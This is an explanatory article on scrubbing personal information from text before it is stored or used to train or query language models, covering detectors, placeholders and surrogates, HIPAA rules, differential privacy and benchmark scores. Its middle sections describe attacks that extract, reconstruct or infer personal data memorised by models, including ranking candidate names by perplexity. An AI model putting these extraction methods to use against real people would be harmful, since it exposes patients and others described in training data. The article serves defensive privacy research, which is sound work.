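# Scrubbing sensitive text before storage to prevent leakage from language models

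## What scrubbing is and which leaks it is meant to stop

Scrubbing means finding the parts of a text that identify people or reveal secrets, and deleting or replacing them before anyone stores the text. Some authors call the same act sanitising or redacting. It began with medical records, which researchers wanted to read without learning who the patients were. Developers of language models took it up because a model can repeat passages from the text it learned from, and because many systems look things up in stored documents when they answer a question. Take an invented sentence from a medical note:

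> Maria Keller, 52, keeper of the lighthouse museum in Ardle, came in on 3 March 2025 with hepatitis B; ring Keller's sister on 555-0143.

### From the note to the stored text

Scrubbing starts with detection, in which a program marks spans (continuous stretches of text) that look sensitive. Most programs combine fixed patterns, for things like phone numbers, with a trained model that labels words as names, places or dates. Here the program would probably mark "Maria Keller", "Ardle", "3 March 2025", the second "Keller" and "555-0143". It would probably miss "keeper of the lighthouse museum", since most of these programs do not check for occupations.

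Scrubbing requires deciding which details to remove. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) divides identifying details into direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, mobile number or medical record number, points to one person by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as birth date, nationality and employer, can do so only in combination with other details. The paper cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postcode together single out between 63 and 87% of the US population.

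In the note, the patient's name is a direct identifier. So is the phone number, because it identifies the sister, who leads to the patient. The age, job, town and date are strong quasi-identifiers, because Ardle probably has only one lighthouse museum. "Hepatitis B" does not identify anyone. It could hurt Keller if a reader linked it to her, but it stays because it is the reason a researcher wants the note.

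Many tools remove everything of a given type without checking whether it helps identify someone. Pilán and colleagues had annotators go through 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and judge, span by span, what had to be removed to conceal the person. The annotators judged a substantial share of the dates, places and similar items harmless. Blanket removal therefore deletes text that could safely stay, and it also misses some text that identifies the person.

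This judgement is hard to make consistently, though. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reports that, in the same cases, annotators classed 63% of the marked words as quasi-identifiers and 4.4% as direct identifiers. Several people independently annotated 274 of the cases, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 by span and 0.79 by character on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gap between the two scores presumably comes from annotators who wanted the same information removed but marked slightly different spans.

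The program then fills or closes each gap and writes the edited sentence to storage. The hospital also has to decide what to do with the original. If it keeps a key that links codes to names, anyone who gets the key can undo the scrub.

### What goes in the gap

If the hospital decides to remove the names, town, date and phone number, it can do so in at least five ways.

| Replacement | The sentence as stored |
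|---|---|
| Deletion | 52, keeper of the lighthouse museum in, came in on with hepatitis B; ring 's sister on. |
| [MASK] | [MASK], 52, keeper of the lighthouse museum in [MASK], came in on [MASK] with hepatitis B; ring [MASK]'s sister on [MASK]. |
| Typed placeholder | [NAME], 52, keeper of the lighthouse museum in [PLACE], came in on [DATE] with hepatitis B; ring [NAME]'s sister on [PHONE]. |
| Consistent pseudonym | PERSON_17, 52, keeper of the lighthouse museum in PLACE_4, came in on DATE_9 with hepatitis B; ring PERSON_17's sister on PHONE_3. |
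| Surrogate | Anna Brandt, 52, keeper of the lighthouse museum in Penry, came in on 11 May 2025 with hepatitis B; ring Brandt's sister on 555-0178. |

Deletion reveals the least about each removed item, but it leaves ungrammatical sentences for the model to learn from. A fixed [MASK] preserves the sentence structure and shows where something was removed. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) chose it for their experiments in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* because it hides the most, though it makes the text somewhat less useful. Their program replaces each detected span with the mask.

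Typed placeholders still show a reader that a person came in on a date, but they lose more information than one might expect. In OpenAI's example for Privacy Filter, its freely available detection model, the recipient's name and the sender's signature in a business email both become [PRIVATE_PERSON], so the two people share one label. The example also loses the date of a product launch, which is not really personal information.

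A researcher following an illness over several years needs consistent pseudonyms, so that PERSON_17 is the same patient in every note. But they also help an attacker, because each further note adds details to the same code. Lukas and colleagues point out that someone who can link those details to outside information has a better chance of identifying the person.

Surrogates are realistic false values of the same type as the originals, and they keep the text natural. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) requires the same false name at every mention in a document, and one that fits the original, so that a Chinese name does not become an American one. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), surrogates preserve more of a message's meaning than placeholders do, scoring 94.85% against 81.59% on one similarity measure.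 However, surrogates are false information that looks true, so a reader cannot tell from the stored sentence that 555-0178 belongs to a stranger or to nobody.

None of the choices in the table helps with a span that the detector missed, such as the museum, which remains in all five versions of the invented note. Sadani and Kumar tested one detector with three kinds of replacement (placeholders, surrogates from a rule-based generator, and a mixture in which a small language model wrote some of the surrogates) and found that 24.9% of the real values remained in the output each time.

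### Counting hits and misses

Recall, precision and F1 measure how well a detector performs. Suppose a page of notes holds 20 sensitive spans, and a detector flags 18 spans, of which 16 are sensitive. Recall is the share of sensitive spans that the detector flagged, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged spans that are sensitive, here 16 out of 18, or about 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.89 / (0.80 + 0.89), or about 0.84.

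For privacy, recall matters most. The two false alarms remove a little content needlessly, while the four misses leave real details in the stored text. Counting spans can also make a detector look better than it is. If it catches "Maria Keller" but misses the later "Keller", it has found half the mentions, yet the surname is still readable. Pilán and colleagues therefore count an identifier as hidden only when the program has masked every occurrence in the document.

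OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter has a precision of 94.04% and a recall of 98.04% on one public benchmark, for an F1 of 96%. At that recall, a collection with a million sensitive spans would still contain about 19,600 of them after scrubbing.

### Scrub and the HIPAA list

The word "scrubbing" comes from Latanya Sweeney, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sweeney (1996), in *Replacing Personally-Identifying Information in Medical Records, the Scrub System*, worked with 275 patient records from a children's record system, including 3,198 letters between doctors. The obvious method, searching the text for the patient's details from the database, found 30–60% of the explicit identifying references, because the letters also named relatives, used nicknames and mentioned other doctors. Scrub, which ran a separate detection algorithm for each type of item and used the result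 with the highest confidence, found 99–100%.

That figure may overstate Scrub's performance somewhat, because it comes from one collection and Sweeney adjusted the system's templates in a training session on the database. Scrub already did much of what later tools do. It replaced a given name with the same substitute each time, could invent names belonging to no known person, and could change every date to the Monday of its week.

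Sweeney also acknowledged that Scrub could not remove implicit information, where a sequence of events points to one person. One of the paper's examples is a patient who developed Hodgkin's disease while serving as US ambassador to England, which identifies the man without naming him. Sweeney called recovering a real identity from scrubbed records "reverse scrubbing", and thought the worst threat came from people with inside knowledge, such as a nurse or a friend of the patient.

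US law then turned the decision about what to remove into a list. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital may treat health data as de-identified if it follows the "Safe Harbor" method, which the online federal code sets out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

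- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code where that area holds more than 20,000 people
- dates other than the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints
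- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person. Alternatively, a qualified expert can analyse the data and document that the risk of identification is very small. A hospital that wants to trace records back later may attach a code if it does not derive the code from information about the patient. A pseudonym computed from the patient's name seems to fail that condition.

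Applying the list to the invented note removes both mentions of Keller, the town, the day and month, and the sister's phone number. The year and the age of 52 may stay. The list does not mention museum jobs, and it leaves unclear whether this one counts as a "unique identifying characteristic". Pilán and colleagues conclude that the HIPAA method de-identifies text but does not anonymise it, which would require removing any details that could identify the person in combination.

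### Where language models come in

Developers can scrub pretraining corpora, fine-tuning data, datastores and logs. Pretraining corpora are the huge general collections from which a model first learns, and they are too large for anyone to read through. Fine-tuning data is smaller and often private, as when a hospital trains an existing model further on its own notes. A datastore is a collection that a model searches while it answers. Logs record what users typed and what the system returned. OpenAI recommends its filter for training, indexing, logging and review.

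How text can leak depends on where it is stored. Training works the text into the model's weights, and nobody can simply delete a sentence from them afterwards. Text in a datastore is supplied to the model when a user asks a question, so it can leak even if the model has memorized none of it, although the owner can still delete the document. Logs can be read by the staff who review them, and may later become training data. Scrubbing takes little computing time compared with training. *LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) measured 0.04 seconds per sample for scrubbing and 0.59 seconds for ordinary training of a model with 7 billion parameters.

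Training text leaks because models can memorise it, meaning that they can reproduce particular strings from it. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each actual next word, so in principle a model would do best by memorising the whole text. For years many researchers assumed that models trained on very large collections did not memorise, because they predicted new text almost as well as their training text, but two studies changed that view.

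In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the model completed the number. They also trained models on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers in those emails. They recommended scrubbing "at every opportunity" but did not consider it an effective defence, because no list of patterns covers unknown formats and typing errors.

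In the second study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenAI's GPT-2, which was already in public use. They generated large amounts of text with the model, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed 604 of them against the training data. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 held contact details, half of them belonging to private people. One passage gave a person's name, address, email, phone and fax number. Some of the memorised text came from a single document, though it was often repeated many times there. All of it came from public web pages, so the harm was slight, but the method would work equally well on a model trained on private notes. They call scrubbing "a first line of defense" because it will always miss some private data.

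A language model can memorise an email address without being able to produce it when asked for it by the owner's name. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested the largest of three GPT-Neo models on 3,238 addresses from the Enron emails. Given the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before an address in the training data, the model completed 8.80% of the addresses correctly. Given a plain question with the owner's name, it produced one correct address. A prompt laid out like an email header raised that to 40. Huang and colleagues judged the risk to any particular person low, since an attacker who already has the surrounding text has little need for the model.

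Larger models may leak more. Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order, and the larger ones leaked more of the Enron addresses. The success rate was almost always zero on invented addresses in the same format, which were not in the training data, so lucky guessing does not explain the result.

### Three attacks on a model

Two of the three attacks that Lukas and colleagues define depend on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The formula is PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)), where n is the number of tokens and Pr is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity on unseen text to judge a model's quality, and lower is better.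 An unusually low value suggests to an attacker that the sentence was in the model's training data.

Suppose now that the hospital trains a model on the invented note without scrubbing it.

- **Extraction** means drawing out any personal information at all, with no knowledge of the training data. The attacker has the model generate thousands of passages and collects the names in them, and "Maria Keller" turns up.
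- **Reconstruction** means filling in a removed span from its context. The attacker holds a scrubbed copy of the note and wants the name in "ring [MASK]'s sister". A public model fills the other gaps with plausible words. The hospital's model then continues the sentence from "ring" many times over, and the attacker tries each name it produces in the gap and keeps the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity.
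- **Inference** means picking the right value from a list. The attacker has a hundred names, say from a local club's membership roll, and ranks them in the same way.

These attacks work fairly well without any defence. Against a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases, Lukas and colleagues extracted about 23% of the personal information their detector had tagged, reconstructed 18% of the names they tried, and picked the right candidate out of 100 in 70% of cases. Reconstruction also weakens part of Huang and colleagues' reassurance, because an organisation that publishes scrubbed documents and offers a model trained on the originals gives the attacker the text surrounding each missing name.

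Scrubbing before training is meant to stop all three attacks, since a model cannot memorise a name that was not in its training data. It does not address what Pilán and colleagues call attribute disclosure. If every case brought by people of one nationality ended in the same verdict, a reader who knows that a person of that nationality is in the collection can work out that person's verdict without tracing any document to anyone.

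The main alternative to scrubbing is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results, a training method M must satisfy Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger protection. Developers meet this limit by capping each example's influence and adding noise. Differential privacy needs no detector for sensitive text, but the noise reduces accuracy, and Lukas and colleagues warn that a detail repeated across many records can still leak.

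## Arguments about what scrubbing can guarantee

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that scrubbing cannot guarantee that a model will reveal nothing private. Whether a fact is private depends on who tells it, to whom and when, and a list of text spans to remove cannot capture this. On this view, a hospital that scrubs its notes cannot promise patients that a model trained on them will not reveal anything private.

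### Why a list of spans falls short

The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory describes a disclosure by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Changing any of them can turn a proper disclosure into a violation. Maria Keller's doctor may tell a nurse that Keller has hepatitis B but may not tell Keller's employer, although the words would be the same.

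Brown and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob asks what she will do about custody of the kids, and Bob later mentions the divorce in a message to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, which still reveals the divorce, and deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob leaves the message to Charlie. The custody question contains no name, number or date. Flagging it would require knowing that custody disputes follow divorces and that Alice wants her divorce kept quiet, which may not appear anywhere in the text.

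What counts as secret also changes over time. More than 300 journalists wrote to each other for over a year about the Panama Papers, leaked records of shell companies, before they published anything. The findings then became public, but the sources' identities had to stay secret. A fixed list of what to remove from the journalists' emails would have either left the findings in while they were still secret or kept removing them after they were public.

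A detector can try to remove the context as well, but then little text is left. In *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022) ran four detectors on two of the messages about Alice. The one that looks for people, organisations, places and dates left the custody question unchanged. One that also removes pronouns, subjects and objects turned it into "[PRON] are [PRON] going to do about [OBJ] of the [OBJ]?", which is safe but nearly useless. It still left the word "divorced" in Bob's message to Charlie. The strictest detector removed that word, but only because it misclassified the adjective as a verb.

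Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, measured how much scrubbing Wikipedia articles worsens a model trained on them. Removing all named entities took out 16.4% of the tokens, and also removing pronouns, subjects and objects raised that to 34.8%. A GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 20.5 when trained on the full text, 24.3 when trained on text without named entities, and 38.7 when trained on the more heavily scrubbed text.

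### A narrower promise

A defender of scrubbing can reply that the hospital only needs to promise to remove specified strings, such as every phone number and social security number. An auditor could check whether it had done so. Brown and colleagues agree that scrubbing is useful for information that is well defined, does not depend on context and does not change.

One of their own examples supports the reply. An Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. She did not write the email and probably had no say in what happened to it, but a program that removes every nine-digit number would remove hers.

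The narrower promise is worth making, but a program that looks for nine digits will miss numbers written partly in words, such as "the first 2 digits are two two". More importantly, the promise covers only certain strings, not whether a reader can identify someone, so the hospital could keep it perfectly and still leave the lighthouse museum in Keller's note. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train shared models only on text that its writers intended for the public. Taken literally, that would rule out training a shared model on hospital notes, however well the hospital scrubbed them.

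*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) applies the objection to chatbots. The paper is about the prompts that users send, not training data, but a chatbot's logs contain the same text. A developer building a system for one task can decide what to remove based on that task, but a general-purpose chatbot needs a single set of rules for both correcting grammar and answering medical questions. The name of a drug may be harmless in a student's essay but revealing in a question about side effects.

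Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts. More than three quarters proposed methods meant for every use, and more than half did not discuss the methods' limits. All 11 publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use. They still think scrubbing is adequate for someone who wants help with casual emails, but not for someone who works with confidential company documents.

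They also consider the reply that an imperfect general tool is better than none, and answer that such a tool can make users careless enough to share more than they otherwise would. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens. They recommend separate systems for uses with very different privacy needs, such as health. That fits the narrower promise, since a list of strings is easier to write for one known purpose.

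### The arithmetic of missed spans

Even the narrower guarantee depends on the detector finding the sensitive strings. OpenAI reports 98% recall for its filter, which means that one in fifty of these strings stays in the text. Recall also varies by the type of string. Lukas and colleagues cite 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers in clinical text.

The risk to one person depends on how often the text mentions them. Suppose a hospital's notes name a patient ten times, and the detector has a 2% chance of missing each mention, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 18%. With 35 mentions, that chance is slightly more than half. To reduce the risk for ten mentions to 1%, the detector would need a recall of 99.9%.

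In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that does not recognise an unusual surname will tend to miss it every time. For 1,000 hypothetical patients with ten mentions each, the table compares independent misses with the opposite extreme, in which the detector catches either all of a patient's mentions or none.

| | Independent misses | All-or-nothing misses |
|---|---|---|
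| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Mentions left in the text | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with at least one mention left | 183 | 20 |
| Mentions left for each of those patients | usually 1 | 10 |

Correlation therefore exposes fewer patients but more thoroughly, and a model is more likely to memorise a name that appears ten times. Correlation also concentrates the risk on particular people. Suppose 950 of the patients have familiar names, which the detector catches 99% of the time, and the other 50 have unusual names, which it catches 79% of the time. Average recall is still 98%, but the chance that at least one mention survives is about 10% for a patient with a familiar name and 91% for a patient with an unusual one.

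Correlated misses are also harder to repair. Once a program has caught a name, it can search the notes for every other copy. If misses are independent, this removes practically every name, because a name survives only if the detector misses all ten mentions. But the search can't remove a name that the detector never catches. Adding a second detector also helps less when misses are correlated. Two detectors with 98% recall and independent errors would together leave only 400 of a million identifiers, compared with 20,000 for one alone, but two that were trained on similar text will miss many of the same ones.

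### By whom and about whom

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training, whatever the record contains, so spans that scrubbing misses do not weaken its guarantee. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding a record can make any result at most e^ε, or about 2.7, times as likely. How much this protects a person depends on what counts as a record. Lukas and colleagues distinguish the people who contributed the data, whom differential privacy protects, from the people the data describes, whom scrubbing protects.

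The difference matters when several people repeat the same secret. Suppose five colleagues each mention in their emails that Jane Doe has cancer, and each person's emails count as one record. Differential privacy ensures that removing any one colleague's emails would barely change the model, so an attacker cannot easily tell whether those emails were in the training data. But the model can still learn the diagnosis from the other four colleagues' emails.

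Differential privacy does limit leakage for groups, but only weakly, because ε becomes kε for k records. With an ε of 1, the factor of 2.7 for one contributor becomes 148 for five and about 22,000 for ten. Brown and colleagues note that actual leakage is often well below these upper limits. Lukas and colleagues add that sensitive facts usually do not circulate widely, so protecting the contributors is often a reasonable way to protect the people they write about.

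Scrubbing has the opposite strengths. If the detector catches "Jane Doe" in all five emails, the model can't learn her name from them, no matter how many people wrote about her. But the scrubbed emails still influence the model, so an attacker might be able to work out that a particular colleague's emails were in the training data.

Repetition matters in real training data too. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy, with ε at most 2. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record, defined as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. By the kε rule, seven copies raise the limit to 14, which corresponds to a factor of more than a million and is practically no guarantee. The team also filtered out some personal information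 before training, so they did not rely on differential privacy alone.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, acknowledge that the model retains essentially nothing about a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested the model on passages that occur at least five times in a large public text collection. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, whereas Google had found no memorisation in a random sample of the model's training data.

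Changing what counts as a record solves part of the problem. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, use the example of an email in which Alice hopes Bob is recovering well from surgery. If a record is everything that one person sent, the guarantee for Bob does not cover Alice's email. They therefore assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, and require the trained model to be nearly the same even if every email Bob sent or received had different text. This covers Alice's email to Bob, but not one in which she tells Carol about his surgery. It also reduces the training data, because the developer has to select emails so that no person has more than a set number.

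### Selective differential privacy

Ordinary differential privacy adds noise for every word, although most words are harmless. In 2021, Shi and colleagues proposed selective differential privacy, which protects only the sensitive ones. A policy function, in practice a detector, labels each token as sensitive or not. The limit set by ε and δ only has to hold for datasets that differ in the sensitive tokens of one record. For example, it applies to two datasets that differ only in whether a record says "My ID is 123" or "My ID is 456". It does not cover a difference between "Hello there" and "Hi there", so the method may reveal which greeting was in the data.

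The training method in that paper works for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. It trains normally on harmless tokens. On sensitive ones, it limits the size of each update and adds noise. It does the same to the summary, which would otherwise carry the secret to the next words. Shi and colleagues prove that the method satisfies their definition. In a test where only digits counted as sensitive, perplexity was 160, compared with 306 under ordinary differential privacy with a similar ε and 61 with no protection.

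The proof covers only what the detector labels as sensitive. If the detector misses a phone number, the method trains on the number without noise, so there is no proven limit on how much the model can reveal about it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*Just Fine-tune Twice* extends the idea to transformers, the design behind current language models. The developer first trains the model normally on scrubbed text, then trains it again on the original text with differential privacy. If no sensitive token remains in the scrubbed text, the whole procedure provably satisfies selective differential privacy with the ε and δ of the second round. This guarantee requires a detector with 100% recall. If the detector misses a name, the model learns from it without noise in the first round, and the noise in the second round cannot undo that.

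For imperfect detectors, the paper suggests also adding a little noise in the first round, in proportion to the detector's estimated miss rate. It describes the resulting ε as an empirical estimate, not a guarantee, because the calculation assumes that every batch of training text contains the same number of missed tokens. Correlated misses would break that assumption because they tend to cluster in particular documents.

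### Confidentially redacted training

Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, point out a dilemma for selective differential privacy. A developer with a perfect detector could mask every secret, which would protect them completely without noise. If the detector is imperfect, the secrets it misses have no guarantee. One answer, from Shi and colleagues (2021), is that a model learns nothing from a mask, while noisy training can still teach it what a social security number looks like. This makes the model more useful but does not protect the secrets the detector misses.

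Zhao and colleagues instead define a secret as confidential if training on the data gives nearly the same results as training on a copy in which a mask replaces that secret, with "nearly" measured by ε and δ as before. Perfect masking makes the two versions of the data identical, so ε and δ are both zero. But it gives no differential privacy guarantee, because the rest of each record still affects the model.

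Their method, confidentially redacted training, has four steps:

1. Replace the second and every later copy of a repeated sentence with a mask.
2. Run a detector and mask the spans that it finds.
3. Run a second, much more cautious detector, which flags any sentence that might still contain a secret.
4. Train with differential privacy on the flagged sentences and on those that contain a mask, and train normally on the rest.

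What they prove about a given secret depends on which detector catches it.

| Outcome for the secret | Limit on what the model reveals about it |
|---|---|
| The main detector masks it | ε = 0 |
| The main detector misses it, but the cautious one flags the sentence | the ε of the private training |
| Both detectors miss it | none |

When a secret occurs several times, the limits for its missed mentions add up. If the main detector misses three mentions and the private training has an ε of 1, the combined ε is 3. The first step helps when people have copied the same sentence, but not when ten different sentences name the same patient.

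Zhao and colleagues also prove an average guarantee for a secret drawn at random from a known distribution. If the main detector misses a share γ of such secrets, ε falls to log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). With an ε of 1 and a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives about 0.16. The paper reports 0.12 for this case, presumably because it holds δ fixed. Either way, scrubbing with even a mediocre detector strengthens the guarantee considerably. But this is an average over secrets, so a patient whose name the main detector never recognises still has an ε of 1.

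The average guarantee also requires the cautious detector to be almost perfect, because its miss rate adds to δ. If it misses 1% of secrets, δ is at least 0.01, while VaultGemma's δ is about one in nine billion. A developer without such a detector can flag every sentence, and so train on the whole scrubbed collection with differential privacy. This removes the reliance on the detector, but it brings back the noise on harmless text that the method was meant to avoid.

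A more recent approach limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing a secret. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition in which the developer sets a separate limit for each secret. For example, an attacker who had at most a 1% chance of guessing a secret beforehand might have at most a 5% chance after seeing the model. A company can then accept more risk for a minor file than for its trading strategy, and add less noise overall. The method assumes the developer already has a list of the secrets and of the training examples that contain each one. Ganesh and colleagues say that drawing up this list is perhaps the hardest part of using their definition in practice, and leave it as an open problem.

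## Tests of automatic detectors of personal information

Published scores for detectors of personal information vary widely, even for the same program. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has an F1 of 0.96 on one benchmark and 0.17 on another. Some of that gap arises because the program does worse on unfamiliar text, but much of it comes from how the testers defined and counted sensitive spans.

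### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors search for patterns. A regular expression describes the form of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits for a US social security number. Many harmless numbers have the same form as sensitive ones, so some programs also apply a checksum, a calculation that valid numbers pass and most others fail.

Payment card numbers use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a common test number, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which become an 8 and seven 2s and add up to 22. The other eight digits are all 1s, so the total is 30 and the number passes. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would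 fail.

The check is useful but can wrongly accept or reject a number. One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so an order number can look like a card number. If a customer mistypes one digit of a real card number, it fails, even though the other fifteen digits are correct. For this reason, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), which describes a detector built at Cisco, relies on the surrounding words instead. Under its rules, "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" contains a card number even though it fails the check, while "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" does not.

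### Names and Presidio

Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes a trained model. In named-entity recognition, people mark the names of persons, organisations and places in a collection of text, often news articles, and a model learns to find similar names from their spelling and the words around them. The model can recognise names that were not in its training text, but it doesn't learn whom the text could harm, so it marks Napoleon as readily as a private person named Maria Keller. It also has no category for passwords.

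Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, combines both methods. It uses regular expressions to find items such as email addresses, card numbers and social security numbers. For names and places, it uses by default a recognition model from spaCy, a language-processing library. Presidio can therefore find every social security number in the standard format, but it misses any name that spaCy's model misses.

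### How Privacy Filter labels a sentence

Privacy Filter is a token classifier, a model that assigns a label to every token in a text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight categories of sensitive text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels that give a token's position in a span: B for the beginning, I for inside, E for the end and S for a single-token span. With the label O, for tokens that are not sensitive, that makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. If each word is one token, "Maria Keller" should receive B-person and E-person, a later "Keller" on its own S-person, and "3 March 2025" B-date, I-date and E-date.

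The position labels help the program decide where a span starts and stops. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities to the two words of a name:

| | B-person | E-person | S-person | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Keller | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Choosing each word's most likely label separately would give B-person followed by O, which starts a name without ending it. The program instead compares whole sequences, considering only those that follow the rules. B followed by E scores 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. S followed by O, which would mask "Maria" and leave "Keller", scores 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. The other permitted sequences score lower, so the program masks the full name.

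A long text has too many possible label sequences to try them all. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by moving through the text one token at a time and keeping only the best path to each label. A worse path to the same label can never overtake the best one, because both have the same options from there on. With 33 labels, this takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per token. Privacy Filter also adds six adjustable weights to the scores. Users more worried about misses than false alarms can use them to penalise long stretches of O and make it easier to start or continue a span.

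OpenAI built the filter from a small language model that it had trained to predict the next token. It replaced the model's output layer with one that produces the 33 labels, let the model use the words on both sides of each token, and trained it on labelled text. Some of that text was synthetic, and a model from the GPT-5 family labelled some of the rest. The filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token, so it can run on a laptop and the unscrubbed text does not have to leave the machine.

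OpenAI designed the filter to mask details about private individuals and leave public information in place. The filter can attempt this distinction because it uses context, whereas patterns cannot. This policy is trained into the filter, so an organisation that wants a different one has to train it further.

### Asking a language model

A developer can also ask a general language model to list the personal details in a text. The model returns each string and its type, and a program then finds and masks those strings in the text. The model can handle any category the developer can describe, including religion or illness, without labelled examples. But it is slow and expensive on large collections, and it sometimes returns an answer that the program cannot read. Using a commercial model also means sending the unscrubbed text to another company.

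GLiNER is a compromise between a prompted model and a token classifier. It is a small model that takes a text and the names of the categories to find, then scores each candidate span against those categories.

Developers often mix designs. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a US government tool that removes personal information in the user's browser before the message goes to a chatbot. It uses rules to find social security and other ID numbers, and a small model to find names and street addresses. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) divides the work in almost the same way.

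### From hospital records to synthetic text

The early benchmarks used real documents. In the i2b2 tasks, research teams competed to find identifiers in clinical records, including notes that follow patients over time (2014) and psychiatric intake records (2016). The Text Anonymization Benchmark (2022) used court cases. Both are carefully labeled, but each covers a narrow range of English text, and clinical records are hard to share. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (*REDACT*, 2026) wanted to compare their benchmark with the i2b2 records but could not complete the data-use agreement in time.

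Most newer benchmarks are synthetic. A program or language model writes messages and forms with invented names and numbers. This makes it easy to cover many languages and categories without exposing anyone's personal information, but real people write less predictably.

OpenAI's main result for Privacy Filter is an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark that covers six European languages. That score is calculated over individual tokens. It falls to 0.926 when only spans with exactly the right boundaries count as correct.

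De Bourcy and colleagues also argue that the benchmark understates the filter's performance because its labels omit some personal details. They had GPT-5.4 review the spans that the filter flagged and the benchmark did not, and it judged about 10,000 of them to be missing labels. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed every time. Excluding all of the spans judged to be missing labels raises the token F1 to 0.974. This correction is reasonable but incomplete, because the review could not find details that the filter and the benchmark both missed, and counting those would lower the score.

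### What happens on other text

The filter did much worse on SPY, a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions. Its F1 was 0.545, with a precision of 41% and a recall of 80%. Further training on 1% of SPY's training examples raised the F1 to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962.

SPY counts only details about the person asking the question as personal information. If a patient names her doctor and the filter masks the name, that counts as a mistake. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the filter learning SPY's definition. The recall is more worrying, because the filter left a fifth of the sensitive tokens in the text. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute this to SPY's unusual account numbers. An organisation with its own numbering scheme would face the same problem and would need labelled examples of its own text to fix it.

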